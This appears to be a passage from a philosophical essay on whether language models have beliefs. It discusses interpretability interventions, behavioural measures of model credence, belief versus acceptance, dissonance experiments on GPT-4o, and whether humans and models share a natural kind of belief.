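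In the 1980s, Lewis offered a more philosophical remedy, arguing that some properties are more natural than others and that what our words mean depends partly on which properties are natural. Having a certain mass is fairly natural, while being in "$r_2$ or $r_3$" isn't. If only reasonably natural properties can fill a role in the Ramsey sentence, the arbitrary collections are ruled out. It is hard to decide what counts as natural inside a neural network, but a sensible proposal is to count the patterns that the network's later parts respond to. Gurnee and colleagues found that their J-space directions connect with the network's weights more broadly than other directions do. This is evidence that those directions are natural in this sense, and it doesn't come from the swaps.

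These remedies work best together. The J-space swaps meet this standard comparatively well because the researchers derived the directions from a thousand general texts, not from the questions they later used as tests. Lindsey and colleagues likewise labelled their features before measuring the effects of changing them. A flexible mapping fitted to the same few names it was tested on would provide very little evidence about belief.

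### Edits the network would never make itself

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no input would produce. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described one way this can happen. Suppose a network has two activations. The first tracks who directed the film, but nothing in the network uses it. The second controls the answer, but in normal operation it is always 0. A sentence about Tarantino produces (−1, 0) and one about Fincher produces (1, 0).

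Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two activations equally. To give the Tarantino sentence the Fincher sentence's value along the diagonal, she has to add (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, a value it never takes by itself, and the answer changes. The patch has combined an activation that records the director but doesn't affect the answer with one that can change the answer but normally doesn't. She might wrongly conclude that she has found where the network stores the director. Wu and colleagues have disputed how much this argument shows, but it is a good reason to check whether each part of an effective direction matters by itself.

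There are milder warning signs in the real experiments. To suppress features, Lindsey and colleagues set them to a negative multiple of their original value. They also had to inject replacements for Texas that weren't US states more strongly than those that were, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the process that was finding a state capital. The extra successes from doubled swaps in the J-space study might likewise come from pushing the network harder than any text would.

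A failed edit can also mislead, because a network may represent the same fact in several places, and changing one copy might have no effect even if that copy normally contributes to the answer. It is safer to use activations taken from real inputs, increase the strength of the edit gradually, and check that unrelated answers stay the same.

### What a passed test supports

If a state passes a well-controlled test, we can conclude that it contributes to some of the model's outputs, over a certain range of inputs, in the way that one clause of Lewis's definition describes. This is much more than a probe can show. But the definition requires one state to fill the whole role, and researchers have tested the clauses on different things. They tested a concept in the J-space for inference and assertion, and a widespread change to the weights for memory and practical tasks.

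Acceptance, a state similar to belief, also passes many of the same tests. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, and reason and act on that basis, without believing it. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede say that acceptance varies with what is practically at stake, whereas belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence. They doubt that current probes can tell the two apart. Swapping a state can't distinguish them either, because swapping an acceptance would also change what the barrister concludes and says. The prompted models that used a false claim until somebody challenged it seem, like the barrister, to have accepted the claim without believing it.

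In a more demanding experiment that combined the methods, researchers could train a model on synthetic documents in which cakes are baked at 450°F, find the state that becomes active when the temperature matters, and replace it with the corresponding state for 350°F. If the oven code, the maintenance estimate and the model's arguments in the debate all went back to normal, a single state would be serving several of the functions of a belief. If only the direct answer changed, the implanted "belief" would be a collection of separate habits.

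## Testing for belief through behaviour

If a model believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, the belief should affect its answers to many questions. The model should report a high probability of disease, recommend a test, and accept a bet that the patient is ill. Anyone who can talk to the model can check this without looking inside it. But they need a way to measure the model's confidence, and the obvious ways all have problems.

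### Measuring a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. If it replies that it is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the researcher records a credence of 0.75. Keeling and Street object that the program picks each token at random, so the same model could have replied "60%" or "90%". Making it reason step by step first doesn't help, because the program samples the reasoning in the same way. People's reports also vary a little between occasions, so a natural response is to ask the model many times and look at the spread.

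Researchers can also ask who directed the film a hundred times and count the answers. If 95 of them name Fincher, they infer a credence of about 0.95. But the count depends on settings that the user controls. Suppose the logits are 2 for Fincher, 1 for Tarantino and 0 for Sofia Coppola, that each name is a single token, and that no other token has any real chance. The softmax formula then gives these expected counts:

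| Temperature | Names the program may pick | Answers naming Fincher, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All three | 87 |
| 1 | All three | 67 |
| 2 | All three | 51 |
| 1 | The likeliest two | 73 |
| 1 | The likeliest one | 100 |

The weights and the question are the same in every row. If the count were the model's credence, a user could make the model certain about Fincher by changing a setting.

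Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and letting the model pick from all the tokens. This makes the settings less arbitrary, but they still see no explanation of why a credence should show up as the frequency of an answer. Their objection is reasonable, since someone asked to name a Fincher film might say *Seven* one day and *Zodiac* the next without being unsure about either. Someone asked repeatedly who directed a certain film might also guess "Tarantino" every time with very little confidence.

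A researcher with access to the output probabilities can skip the sampling and read off the probability of "Yes". Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" the probabilities are 0.60 for "Yes", 0.10 for "Absolutely", 0.10 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably", 0.03 for "Unsure" and 0.05 for irrelevant tokens. "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.60. Adding "Absolutely", which means the same thing here, gives 0.70. Dividing that by 0.80, the total for "Yes", "Absolutely" and "No", gives about 0.88. All three calculations ignore "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of "Probably" with a 60% chance of "Yes". Rewording the question can change all of these numbers.

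These objections refute the view that a credence is just the result of a single measurement. They are weaker if we treat each measurement as imperfect evidence of an underlying state, and ask whether different measurements agree well enough to suggest a common source.

### One hidden number and sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder took this approach in their study of kidney disease, the game Werewolf and social science experiments. They used 500 cases from each area and asked the model for sixteen outputs per case. Three were estimates: a probability, a choice on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen were binary decisions, such as whether to screen a patient, whether to vote a player out, or which version of an experiment to follow up.

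They call the hidden number behind all sixteen answers $z$, and for each decision they related it to the model's choice $a$ as follows:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a=1\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,\operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $a=1$ means, for example, that the model recommends screening. (The logit here is a rescaled probability, not the score that a model gives a token.) For a given question, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every patient, and only $z$ varies between patients. Smolin and Wilder also required the model's numerical estimates to equal $z$ on average, so that $z$ is on the scale of a probability.

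Suppose that $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 2$ for the screening question, and that a model's estimates for a patient suggest a $z$ of 0.4. Then $\operatorname{logit}(0.4)$ is about −0.41, the right-hand side is about 1.19, and the predicted chance that the model recommends screening is 77%. For a patient with a $z$ of 0.1, the chance is 8%. It is 50% when $z$ is about 0.27, which is the model's threshold for this decision. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 8, the threshold would be the same, but the predicted chance would rise to 99% for the first patient and fall almost to zero for the second. A larger $\beta$ therefore means the model applies its threshold more strictly.

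The formula is deliberately restrictive because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any behaviour if the relation between the number and the choices were allowed to be complicated enough. Flexible mappings create a similar problem in intervention tests. Because $\beta$ has to be positive, a higher $z$ can only make the model more inclined to screen.

The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on some cases and made predictions for others. For a new patient, they inferred $z$ from the three estimates alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were also more likely to act when $z$ was higher, but the relationship was noisy. The results for these models may even slightly overstate its strength, because the researchers kept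 only cases in which they could read all sixteen answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, they dropped over a third of the Werewolf cases.

### Three versions of the same decision

Twelve of the thirteen decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least a third. The second described missing a case as twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise.

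Anyone who only wants the best average result should treat these as the same decision. Let $p$ be the probability of disease. The bet has an expected value of $2p - (1-p)$, or $3p - 1$, which is positive when $p$ is above a third. The expected loss is $2p$ without screening and $1-p$ with it, so screening is better when $2p > 1-p$, or again when $p$ is above a third. More generally, a bet that wins $r$ points for every point at risk matches a threshold of $1/(r+1)$. The researchers used values of $r$ that gave thresholds of about 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

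GPT-5.6 Terra came close to applying the threshold in the instructions in every version of the question. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still had degrees of belief but translated them into decisions inconsistently. They also note that reluctance to bet may come from a dislike of risk, which isn't irrational. A person who thinks rain is likely can be just as bad at working out what odds to accept.

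To see how far the relation between $z$ and action generalised, they fitted a version of the formula to two kinds of prompt and predicted answers to the third:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a=1\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold that the prompt implies, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all three versions. The researchers also fitted the formula to two subject areas and tested it on the third. In a final test, they changed both the subject area and the kind of prompt. For the best models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly even in this last test, and accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. So a strong model's votes in Werewolf helped predict its medical decisions, as one would expect if the same kind of state guided both.

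The study also partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about asking a model directly. For the best models, one reported probability had over 90% of the predictive success that the researchers got from all the other answers together. A single report still varies by chance, but in these models it apparently stays close to whatever drives the decisions.

Another check tested whether a model's screening decisions used information about the patient that $z$, its supposed degree of belief, left out. A model would be using such information if, among patients with the same $z$, the ones it chose to screen were more often ill than the ones it didn't. In the most capable models, this leftover information averaged less than 5% of its possible scale.

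### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Every prompt contained the whole case and an instruction to reason before answering. The model could therefore have formed its opinion afresh each time and reached much the same one, so the agreement between its answers doesn't require a stored belief about the patient.

In a branching experiment, Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's reasoning affects the probabilities it gives. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each area, had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a larger version of the experiment, answers given after one piece of reasoning predicted decisions made after that same piece better than decisions made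 after a different one.

This supports treating a model in a particular conversation as the believer, since a model can start from the same facts in two conversations and reach different opinions. Still, answers from one line of reasoning usually helped somewhat to predict the decisions that followed another. The shared weights and facts seem to set a rough range for the opinion, and the reasoning determines where in that range it falls.

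Smolin and Wilder measured only how well $z$ predicts answers. They take no position on what $z$ is or whether a belief also needs a certain kind of internal state. Each problem called for a single decision between two answers, so they didn't test whether an opinion lasts through a long task. In a blog post, Wilder adds that being predictable (as a clock is) isn't enough for having beliefs. He thinks the predictions have to come from treating the system as at least roughly rational, because one can explain any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and desires. An interpretationist could take the results as good evidence of belief. For a functionalist, they support the clauses on evidence, action and assertion, but provide little evidence about memory or revision.

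### Belief and acceptance

A barrister who accepts that her client is innocent would also reason and act consistently for the length of the trial. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede say we have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes, and see which affects behaviour, to tell acceptance from belief.

Suppose a model is helping a caterer, and a cake is labelled "contains no nuts". To test the effect of evidence, we could change the label to "may contain nuts" and keep the guests the same. To test the effect of stakes, we could keep the label and tell the model that one of the guests has a severe allergy. We would then measure the model's reported confidence that the cake is nut-free, whether it would take a small bet that a laboratory test would find no nuts, and whether it serves the cake without checking.

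| | If the model believes the cake is nut-free | If the model only accepts it for this job |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence changes and the stakes don't | Confidence, the small bet and the decision to serve all shift | The model can go on planning as if the cake were nut-free while the job stays the same |
| The stakes change and the evidence doesn't | Confidence and the small bet stay the same, and only the decision to serve may change | The model stops using "the cake is nut-free" as a premise, although it has learned nothing new about the cake |

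The test includes a small bet because a believer's actions should also depend on the stakes. Suppose the model is 97% confident that a cake contains no nuts. If serving a cake with nuts would be about as bad as serving a safe one would be good, the model should serve the cake whenever its confidence is above 50%. If the mistake would be a thousand times worse, the model should serve the cake only if its confidence is above 99.9%, so it should check first. Its belief is the same in both cases. Anyone who watched only the decision to serve might wrongly conclude that the model had merely accepted that the cake was safe.

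Smolin and Wilder's study bears on the second row, though they didn't design it to separate belief from acceptance. Their prompts made missing a sick patient from 2 to 19 times as bad as a needless test. A model that started treating patients as ill because mistakes had become more serious would have screened people below the threshold implied by those ratios. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to that threshold, as we would expect if it were acting on belief. But these stakes were numbers in a prompt, which may not affect a model the way a caterer's warning about an allergic guest would.

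In another experiment, which Friedman and Duede describe, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a choice between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read about the subject or debated it, their stated opinions shifted and their choices shifted to match. This could be belief responding to evidence, or it could be acceptance, since a debate gives a model a new role as well as new arguments. Researchers could separate the two by having a model debate the ban without any new evidence, or read the evidence without taking a side.

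Fragmented belief makes the test harder to interpret. The firefighters who predicted the same fire differently depending on who had lit it may have had two beliefs that different descriptions brought to mind. A model whose confidence changed with the wording of the question might also have fragmented beliefs. If its confidence changed with how serious a mistake would be but stayed the same under every rewording, acceptance would be the better explanation.

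### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The tests so far have been for behaviour that any reasonable believer would show. Psychofunctionalists want to know whether models also show the less reasonable patterns that experiments have found in people. In the best-known attempt to find out, *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a version of the classic essay experiment on cognitive dissonance.

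Researchers had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about a topic in statistics. After each essay, they told it that the next task was unrelated, asked it to set the essay aside and rely on its broad knowledge, and had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Its ratings shifted strongly in the direction of the essay it had just written.

This result is easy to explain without dissonance. A language model continues the text in front of it, and a page of praise makes more praise likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect, after the stretch of text that a model can process at once. They reasoned that such an effect shouldn't depend on whether the model chose its side, whereas dissonance theory says that choice matters. They therefore predicted that choice would make no difference, and tested this in a second study with 900 essays. In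 half of the cases they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, and in the other half they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

| Essay | Average rating when ordered | Average rating when "free" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Statistics | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The ratings are in standard deviations from the overall average. Choice made a clear difference after essays for Putin and a smaller one after essays against him. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the quality and tone of all 600 essays about Putin to check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it was free to choose. The effect of choice remained after they controlled for quality and tone.

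Giving GPT-4o a choice had a real but modest effect. About three quarters of the shift, measured against the statistics essays, occurred even when GPT-4o was following orders. Dissonance theory predicts little change in that condition, because a person under orders has an excuse for what they wrote. Lehr and colleagues accept that something like a context window effect may account for this part of the shift, and claim only that the rest is an analogue of human dissonance.

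Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that the context window isn't a rival hypothesis, because everything a language model does depends on the text in it. This is true, but it doesn't count against dissonance. Everything people do depends on their neurons, and psychologists can still ask whether dissonance explains some of it.

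Cummins and colleagues' experimental objection is more serious. They found that an essay's tone shifted GPT-4o's ratings even when GPT-4o hadn't written the essay. Reading someone else's praise of Putin gives a person no reason to feel inconsistent. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that they never claimed more than mimicry of dissonance, and they present new data that they think invalidate the critics' evidence. An experiment that varied both authorship and choice would be a good way to settle the dispute. If the words "you can freely choose" increased the shift only for essays the model had written, the critics would have to explain that difference.

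In the replication across 39 laboratories, feeling free to refuse made no detectable difference to people's attitudes, so GPT-4o's choice effect fits the textbook account of dissonance better than the results from thousands of human participants do. If the model shared the human mechanism, we might expect it to share people's weak response to choice. Lehr and colleagues' findings are roughly what we would expect if the model had learned how people are supposed to behave from the many descriptions of the classic experiments. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different essays and instructions.

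### Perseverance and updating

People sometimes keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. GPT-4o did something similar when the essay affected its ratings despite instructions to set it aside, but nobody had told it that the essay was false. A closer test would give a model fabricated scores on some task, reveal that they were fabricated, and compare its later estimate of its own ability with that of a model that never saw any scores. As in the human experiment, some models should also get an explanation of how such impressions can persist after the evidence for them is discredited.

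Studies of how models respond to contrary evidence come fairly close to testing for belief. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide over three rounds whether to convict a defendant. A juror might start with even odds of guilt, hear evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty, and then hear evidence that is twice as likely if he is innocent. By Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt go from 1 to 4 and then to 2, so the probability of guilt should end at about 0.67. A juror who ends well above that has discounted the later evidence. Large models followed the Bayesian pattern moderately well, but tended to discount weak evidence that contradicted a stronger early signal. They still departed from Bayes' rule when told to update by it.

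In *DERELAB* (2026), models had to say whether new information weakened a conclusion and whether the conclusion still followed. For example, "Pip is a penguin" weakens the conclusion that Pip the bird can fly. Several models correctly labelled such information as weakening but, in the same turn, answered that the conclusion still held. This resembles the human tendency to admit the force of an objection and carry on regardless. But when the order differed from the standard one, the share that Gemma-4-31B labelled correctly fell from 97% to 26%. Such a model may have no settled view of what the evidence shows, in which case it isn't disregarding an objection as a person would.

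Models usually match people poorly in direct comparisons. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether real arguments would change their minds, and their judgements agreed only slightly with those of people who had faced the same arguments. Some models were persuaded too easily and others hardly ever. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on three topics and update their opinions, then asked six models to simulate each person. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to identify which comments people found convincing.

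In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), however, 45 people who read transcripts generally thought that the models had changed their minds in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. This is compatible with the other findings, since a model can respond reasonably to an argument that left most people unmoved. Sensible updating matters more here than an exact match with people, because people differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded, and we don't say that stubborn people lack beliefs. Pohl and colleagues also measured how well a model predicts other people's changes of mind, which is a separate skill from changing its own.

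### Imitation as a rival explanation

Human writing is full of people who weigh evidence, defend their choices and refuse to admit mistakes, and it includes a century of psychology describing these habits. A model could produce human-like patterns of behaviour by continuing the text as a person would, so Keeling and Street's doubt about models' self-reports applies to these patterns too.

Models can produce such patterns on request. In the courtroom study, large models could follow several rules for updating, including one that favours earlier commitments and one that favours a coherent story. A model that can discount contrary evidence when prompted to might also do so when the conversation merely resembles one in which people are stubborn.

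A human-like pattern is stronger evidence of human-like belief when a model that was only imitating people would be less likely to produce it. Suppose we start out 30% confident that a model has a belief-like state of the human kind. If such a state would produce a familiar pattern 90% of the time and imitation would produce it 80% of the time, observing the pattern raises our confidence only to about 33%. If another pattern would occur 70% of the time with the state but only 10% of the time with imitation, observing it would raise our confidence to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the most famous human biases may be the least useful ones to test. Relatedly, Friedman and Duede recommend that researchers use severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false.

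**Novel tasks.** A researcher can look for situations in which human text gives a model little to copy. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) sets out an experiment with coins that could serve this purpose. The model sees a record of tosses, then 8, 16 or 32 new ones, and has to predict the next outcome. Suppose one record has 6 heads in 10 tosses and another has 60 in 100, so both favour heads to the same degree. If 16 new tosses include only 4 heads, the first record becomes 10 heads in 26, or 38%, and the model should switch to tails. The second becomes 64 in 116, or 55%, and the model should stay with heads. To get both right, a model has to keep track of the amount of evidence as well as its direction. The sequences can be new, although the idea that more evidence makes an opinion harder to shift is old.

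Tests for human biases are most informative when people's behaviour differs from the textbook account. Researchers could run a new experiment on people, keep the results unpublished, and then run the same experiment on a model. If the model's behaviour matched the textbook account and not the people's behaviour, the model would more likely be imitating the textbook.

Researchers could remove all discussion of cognitive dissonance from a model's training text and test whether the model still shows the effect. This would be expensive but possible, at least for a small model. Removing every example of dissonance would be much harder, because novels, memoirs and online arguments are full of people who talk themselves into liking what they have done. If the effect remained after only the discussion was removed, the model wouldn't be repeating descriptions of it from psychology, but it could still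 have learned the pattern from those examples. The Othello network avoids this problem because it was trained only on lists of moves, so it can't have copied the way people talk about a board. However, it is no use for studying dissonance.

Even a successful filtering experiment would only show where a model's habit came from, and people also learn from others how to argue and justify themselves. Evidence against the model having the same kind of beliefs as people would have to show that it reproduces the sentences people write without any state that plays the role that beliefs play in people.

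Researchers who can edit a model's activations could test Lehr and colleagues' explanation more directly. If the choice effect depends on the model representing that it chose its essay, changing this representation from "chose" to "was ordered" should remove the extra shift, even if the conversation text stays the same. If weakening a general representation of praise removes the whole shift instead, the critics are probably right.

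Researchers could do the same with Smolin and Wilder's hidden number. Suppose they found a state in an open model that tracked $z$, and raised it from the level typical of $z = 0.1$ to the level typical of $z = 0.4$. In our example, the model's chance of recommending screening should rise from 8% to about 77%. Its reported probability should rise to about 40%, and it should start accepting the bets that are good at that probability while still refusing the others. The model couldn't produce this result just by copying what people write, because the prompt wouldn't have changed, though it might have acquired the state by learning to imitate people who weigh evidence.

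## Whether humans and models share a natural kind

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for Inga.

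The philosopher Robert Rupert replied in 2004 that human memory has features a notebook lacks. People remember a word better if they came up with it themselves than if they only read it. After learning to pair one word with another, they find it harder to pair the first word with a new one. A notebook need not show either effect, so a psychologist who knew everything about Inga's memory could predict very little about Otto's entries beyond what follows from the role that both play.

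A language model's state could be like the notebook entry. It might fit the definition of belief, guide sensible bets, and change the answers it should when researchers edit it, yet have nothing else in common with the film-goer's belief. For an analytic functionalist, that could be enough to call both states beliefs. But anyone who wants to use human psychology to predict what models will do has to ask whether the two states belong to one natural kind. Members of a natural kind share causes or mechanisms, so discoveries about some of them tend to hold for the others.

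### What makes a grouping a kind

Khalidi's *Cognitive Kinds* (2023) traces this idea to the nineteenth-century philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. They thought scientists should group things by properties that go together, because such groups support generalisations. Khalidi adds that something causes the properties to go together, and that the generalisations usually have exceptions. He also thinks artificial things, including AI systems, can belong to kinds, so we can't exclude a model just because people built it.

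Richard Boyd thought that a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. Someone who believes that Fincher directed *Fight Club* will usually name him when asked, draw conclusions about his other films and bet on him in a quiz. If you convince her otherwise, she will stop doing all three, plausibly because her speech, reasoning and choices all draw on one stored representation. For a model's belief to belong to the same kind, its answers, inferences and decisions would have to occur together for the same reason. They might instead come from separate parts of the network that give matching results only because they were trained on the same texts. A correction could then change one without changing the others. Slocum and colleagues saw something like this when AlphaEdit implanted one consequence of a false claim without the rest.

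Khalidi finds a strict version of Boyd's account too demanding, because sometimes no single mechanism holds the properties together, and sometimes independent causes keep producing the same combination. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties with systematic causes and effects. On this account, the model's state and the film-goer's could belong to the same kind even though training produced one and a trip to the cinema produced the other. But calling them one kind is useful only if they share some causal connections beyond the six clauses of the toy theory, since we already put those clauses into the definition.

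In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis suggested that properties like mass and charge are perfectly natural, and that other properties are less natural the more complicated it is to define them in terms of these. Such a definition of belief would be absurdly long for people as well as models, so this measure helps only when we compare candidates. Lewis also thought that when several properties fit our use of a word about equally well, the word refers to the most natural one. Suppose "belief" fits both a state found only in humans and a broader type that includes states of models. If the human state turned out to be much more unified, the word might refer to that state alone, even if people readily apply it to chatbots.

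### Whether discoveries carry over

We can test whether humans and models share a kind by taking a fact about human belief or memory that isn't part of the definition, predicting that it also holds for models, and checking. Predicting from models to people is just as good a test.

In the podcast interview *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Carroll, 2026), the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada gives several examples of findings about humans that carried over to language models. People who try to recall a list of words do best with the first and last ones. Recalling a word also brings its neighbours on the list to mind, especially the next word. Sripada says models show all these patterns with lists in their prompts. Psychologists described the patterns decades before language models existed, so this is a fair success.

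The same pattern can have different causes. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that models have near-perfect short-term memory and can recall specific words from many pages earlier. Models also have far more knowledge than human readers because they retain so much of what they were trained on. Oh and Linzen think both differences contribute to a growing discrepancy between models and people. If a model neglects the middle of a list, the words are presumably still available to it, whereas a person may have forgotten them. Findings about how human memories fade would then be a poor guide to models.

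Other effects don't seem to carry over at all. People recognise a word faster if they have seen it recently, which psychologists call repetition priming. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) uses this effect to compare humans with base models (which have had only pre-training) and models further trained to follow instructions, and reports divergent processing. If the two types of model differ from each other as well as from humans, even "language model" may be too broad a category for some generalisations about memory.

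We can also test whether a discovery about models holds for humans. In "The Reversal Curse" (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of reversed questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Models did much better when the fact was in the prompt, where they could use it in either direction. People who have learned random pairs of words recall them about equally well in both directions, so this asymmetry in how models store information doesn't seem to hold for us. The comparison is rough, since a pair of random words isn't a fact about a family, and most people who know of Tom Cruise have never heard of his mother.

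In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) warns against concluding that we think like chatbots just because they talk like us, since similar language doesn't imply similar cognitive architecture. A successful prediction that could have failed is much better evidence than a general impression of likeness.

Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of similarity, because a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one. Feiman, quoted in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026), says that language models were on average more human-like than other AI models, even when they were wrong. This favours language models over the alternatives as models of people, but it doesn't show how close they are to people, since the alternatives may have been very different from us.

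### One bias and two explanations

A juror who has formed an opinion often discounts evidence against it, and the large models in the courtroom study tended to do the same. We can describe the bias with a number $w$:

$$\ln(\text{new odds}) = \ln(\text{old odds}) + w \ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$. If a juror puts the odds of guilt at 4 and then hears evidence in the defendant's favour with a likelihood ratio of ½, her odds should fall to 2, a probability of 0.67. If $w$ is 0.5 for evidence she dislikes, her odds fall only to about 2.83, a probability of 0.74.

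Now suppose that $w$ is about 0.5 for contrary evidence in both people and a model. They may share a mechanism, such as an existing opinion that draws attention to whatever fits it. Or the model may have read a great many stories about stubborn jurors and be continuing the text in the same way. Both explanations fit the original result, but they predict different results if we change the training or the task:

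| Change | If they share a mechanism | If the model copies text |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the training text so that characters readily change their minds | $w$ stays near 0.5 | $w$ rises towards 1 |
| Replace the trial with an invented problem, such as which of two machines made a batch of beads | $w$ stays near 0.5 | $w$ changes, unless the problem reads like a trial |
| Make the model follow an unrelated rule at the same time | $w$ changes as it does in people with an extra task | There is no reason to expect the human pattern |
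| Suppress the state that represents the current opinion while the model reads the new evidence, then restore it | $w$ rises towards 1 | $w$ stays near 0.5, because the text is the same |

The result of changing the training text is easier to interpret if the bias survives. If the bias disappears, the original model may still have shared the human mechanism, because it may have needed the stories in the original text to learn it. If the bias survives in the bead problem, the model isn't copying it from particular trials, but it may still have a general habit of writing like a stubborn person. Suppressing the opinion is the best way to distinguish that habit from the human mechanism, provided we have found the right state.

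Sripada told Carroll about similar tests on a simpler effect, seen in the Stroop task, where people have to name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slow when the word "red" is in blue ink, because the habit of reading it competes with the instruction. Sripada's laboratory gave Gemma 2B, a small base model, sentences like "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is…", which it tends to complete with "red". The laboratory then added a rule at the start that swapped the colours.

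The researchers found separate causal pathways for the habit and the rule. Extra training that strengthened the habit had the effects they predicted. When they made the rule very long, the model applied it less well, but only when the rule and habit conflicted, as one would expect in an overloaded person. The model also showed an effect found in people, the congruency sequence effect, in which a conflict causes less trouble when it comes just after another one.

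Sripada described these results before publishing them, so other researchers still have to check the details. The basic effect is weak evidence, because any system that adds a strong habit to a weaker instruction will do worse when the two conflict. The selective effect of a long rule is better evidence, and the sequence effect is probably better still, because it isn't obvious why a crude mixture of habit and instruction would produce it. A base model is also unlikely to be copying descriptions of how people perform on a task about crayons. But a conflict between a habit and a rule isn't a change of belief, so the experiment is more useful here as a design to imitate than as evidence about belief.

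### The level at which mechanisms have to match

Lindsey and colleagues, who swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also studied how that model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer while another finds the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

Claude and a schoolchild give the same answer to an arithmetic problem by different steps. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the answer, but it matters a great deal for predicting mistakes, because we can't infer where Claude will go wrong from the fact that children slip up when they carry. So the level of detail at which two mechanisms have to match depends on which generalisations we want to apply to both. For belief, the relevant level seems to be the states that represent propositions and the processes that form, combine and revise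 them. This level is coarser than the firing of neurons but finer than agreement about answers.

The same reasoning explains why some famous mistakes matter less than they seem to. Language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". Sripada says this happened because models receive text as tokens and rarely deal with single letters, and he doesn't think handling letters is a core principle of human thought. This seems right for belief too, since someone who can't read may have many beliefs about strawberries. But researchers could call any mismatch superficial after finding it, so they should decide which level matters before they make the comparison.

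In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from ours. They have a point about competence, since Claude's way of adding is a good way to add. But that doesn't show that Claude adds as we do, and someone can deny that a model's belief is the same kind of state as ours without thinking the model's state is worse.

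### Why such different systems might converge

Sripada thinks models are our "cognitive cousins", and he and the psychologist Richard Lewis argue for this partly from the way transformers compute. Many cognitive scientists model the mind as a production system, which has a central memory and a large set of if-then rules. Sripada illustrates this with a tea-making robot that fills the kettle if it is empty and boils the water if it is cold. The robot can still make tea if somebody has put ice cubes in the kettle, because it responds to the current situation instead of following a fixed list of steps.

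A transformer similarly passes a running record from layer to layer, and each layer adds small changes that depend on what the record contains. Attention works like a graded if-then rule, in which the network adds more of an earlier token's value the better that token's key matches the current token's query. The engineers who designed this weren't copying psychologists, so Sripada counts the similarity as a real convergence.

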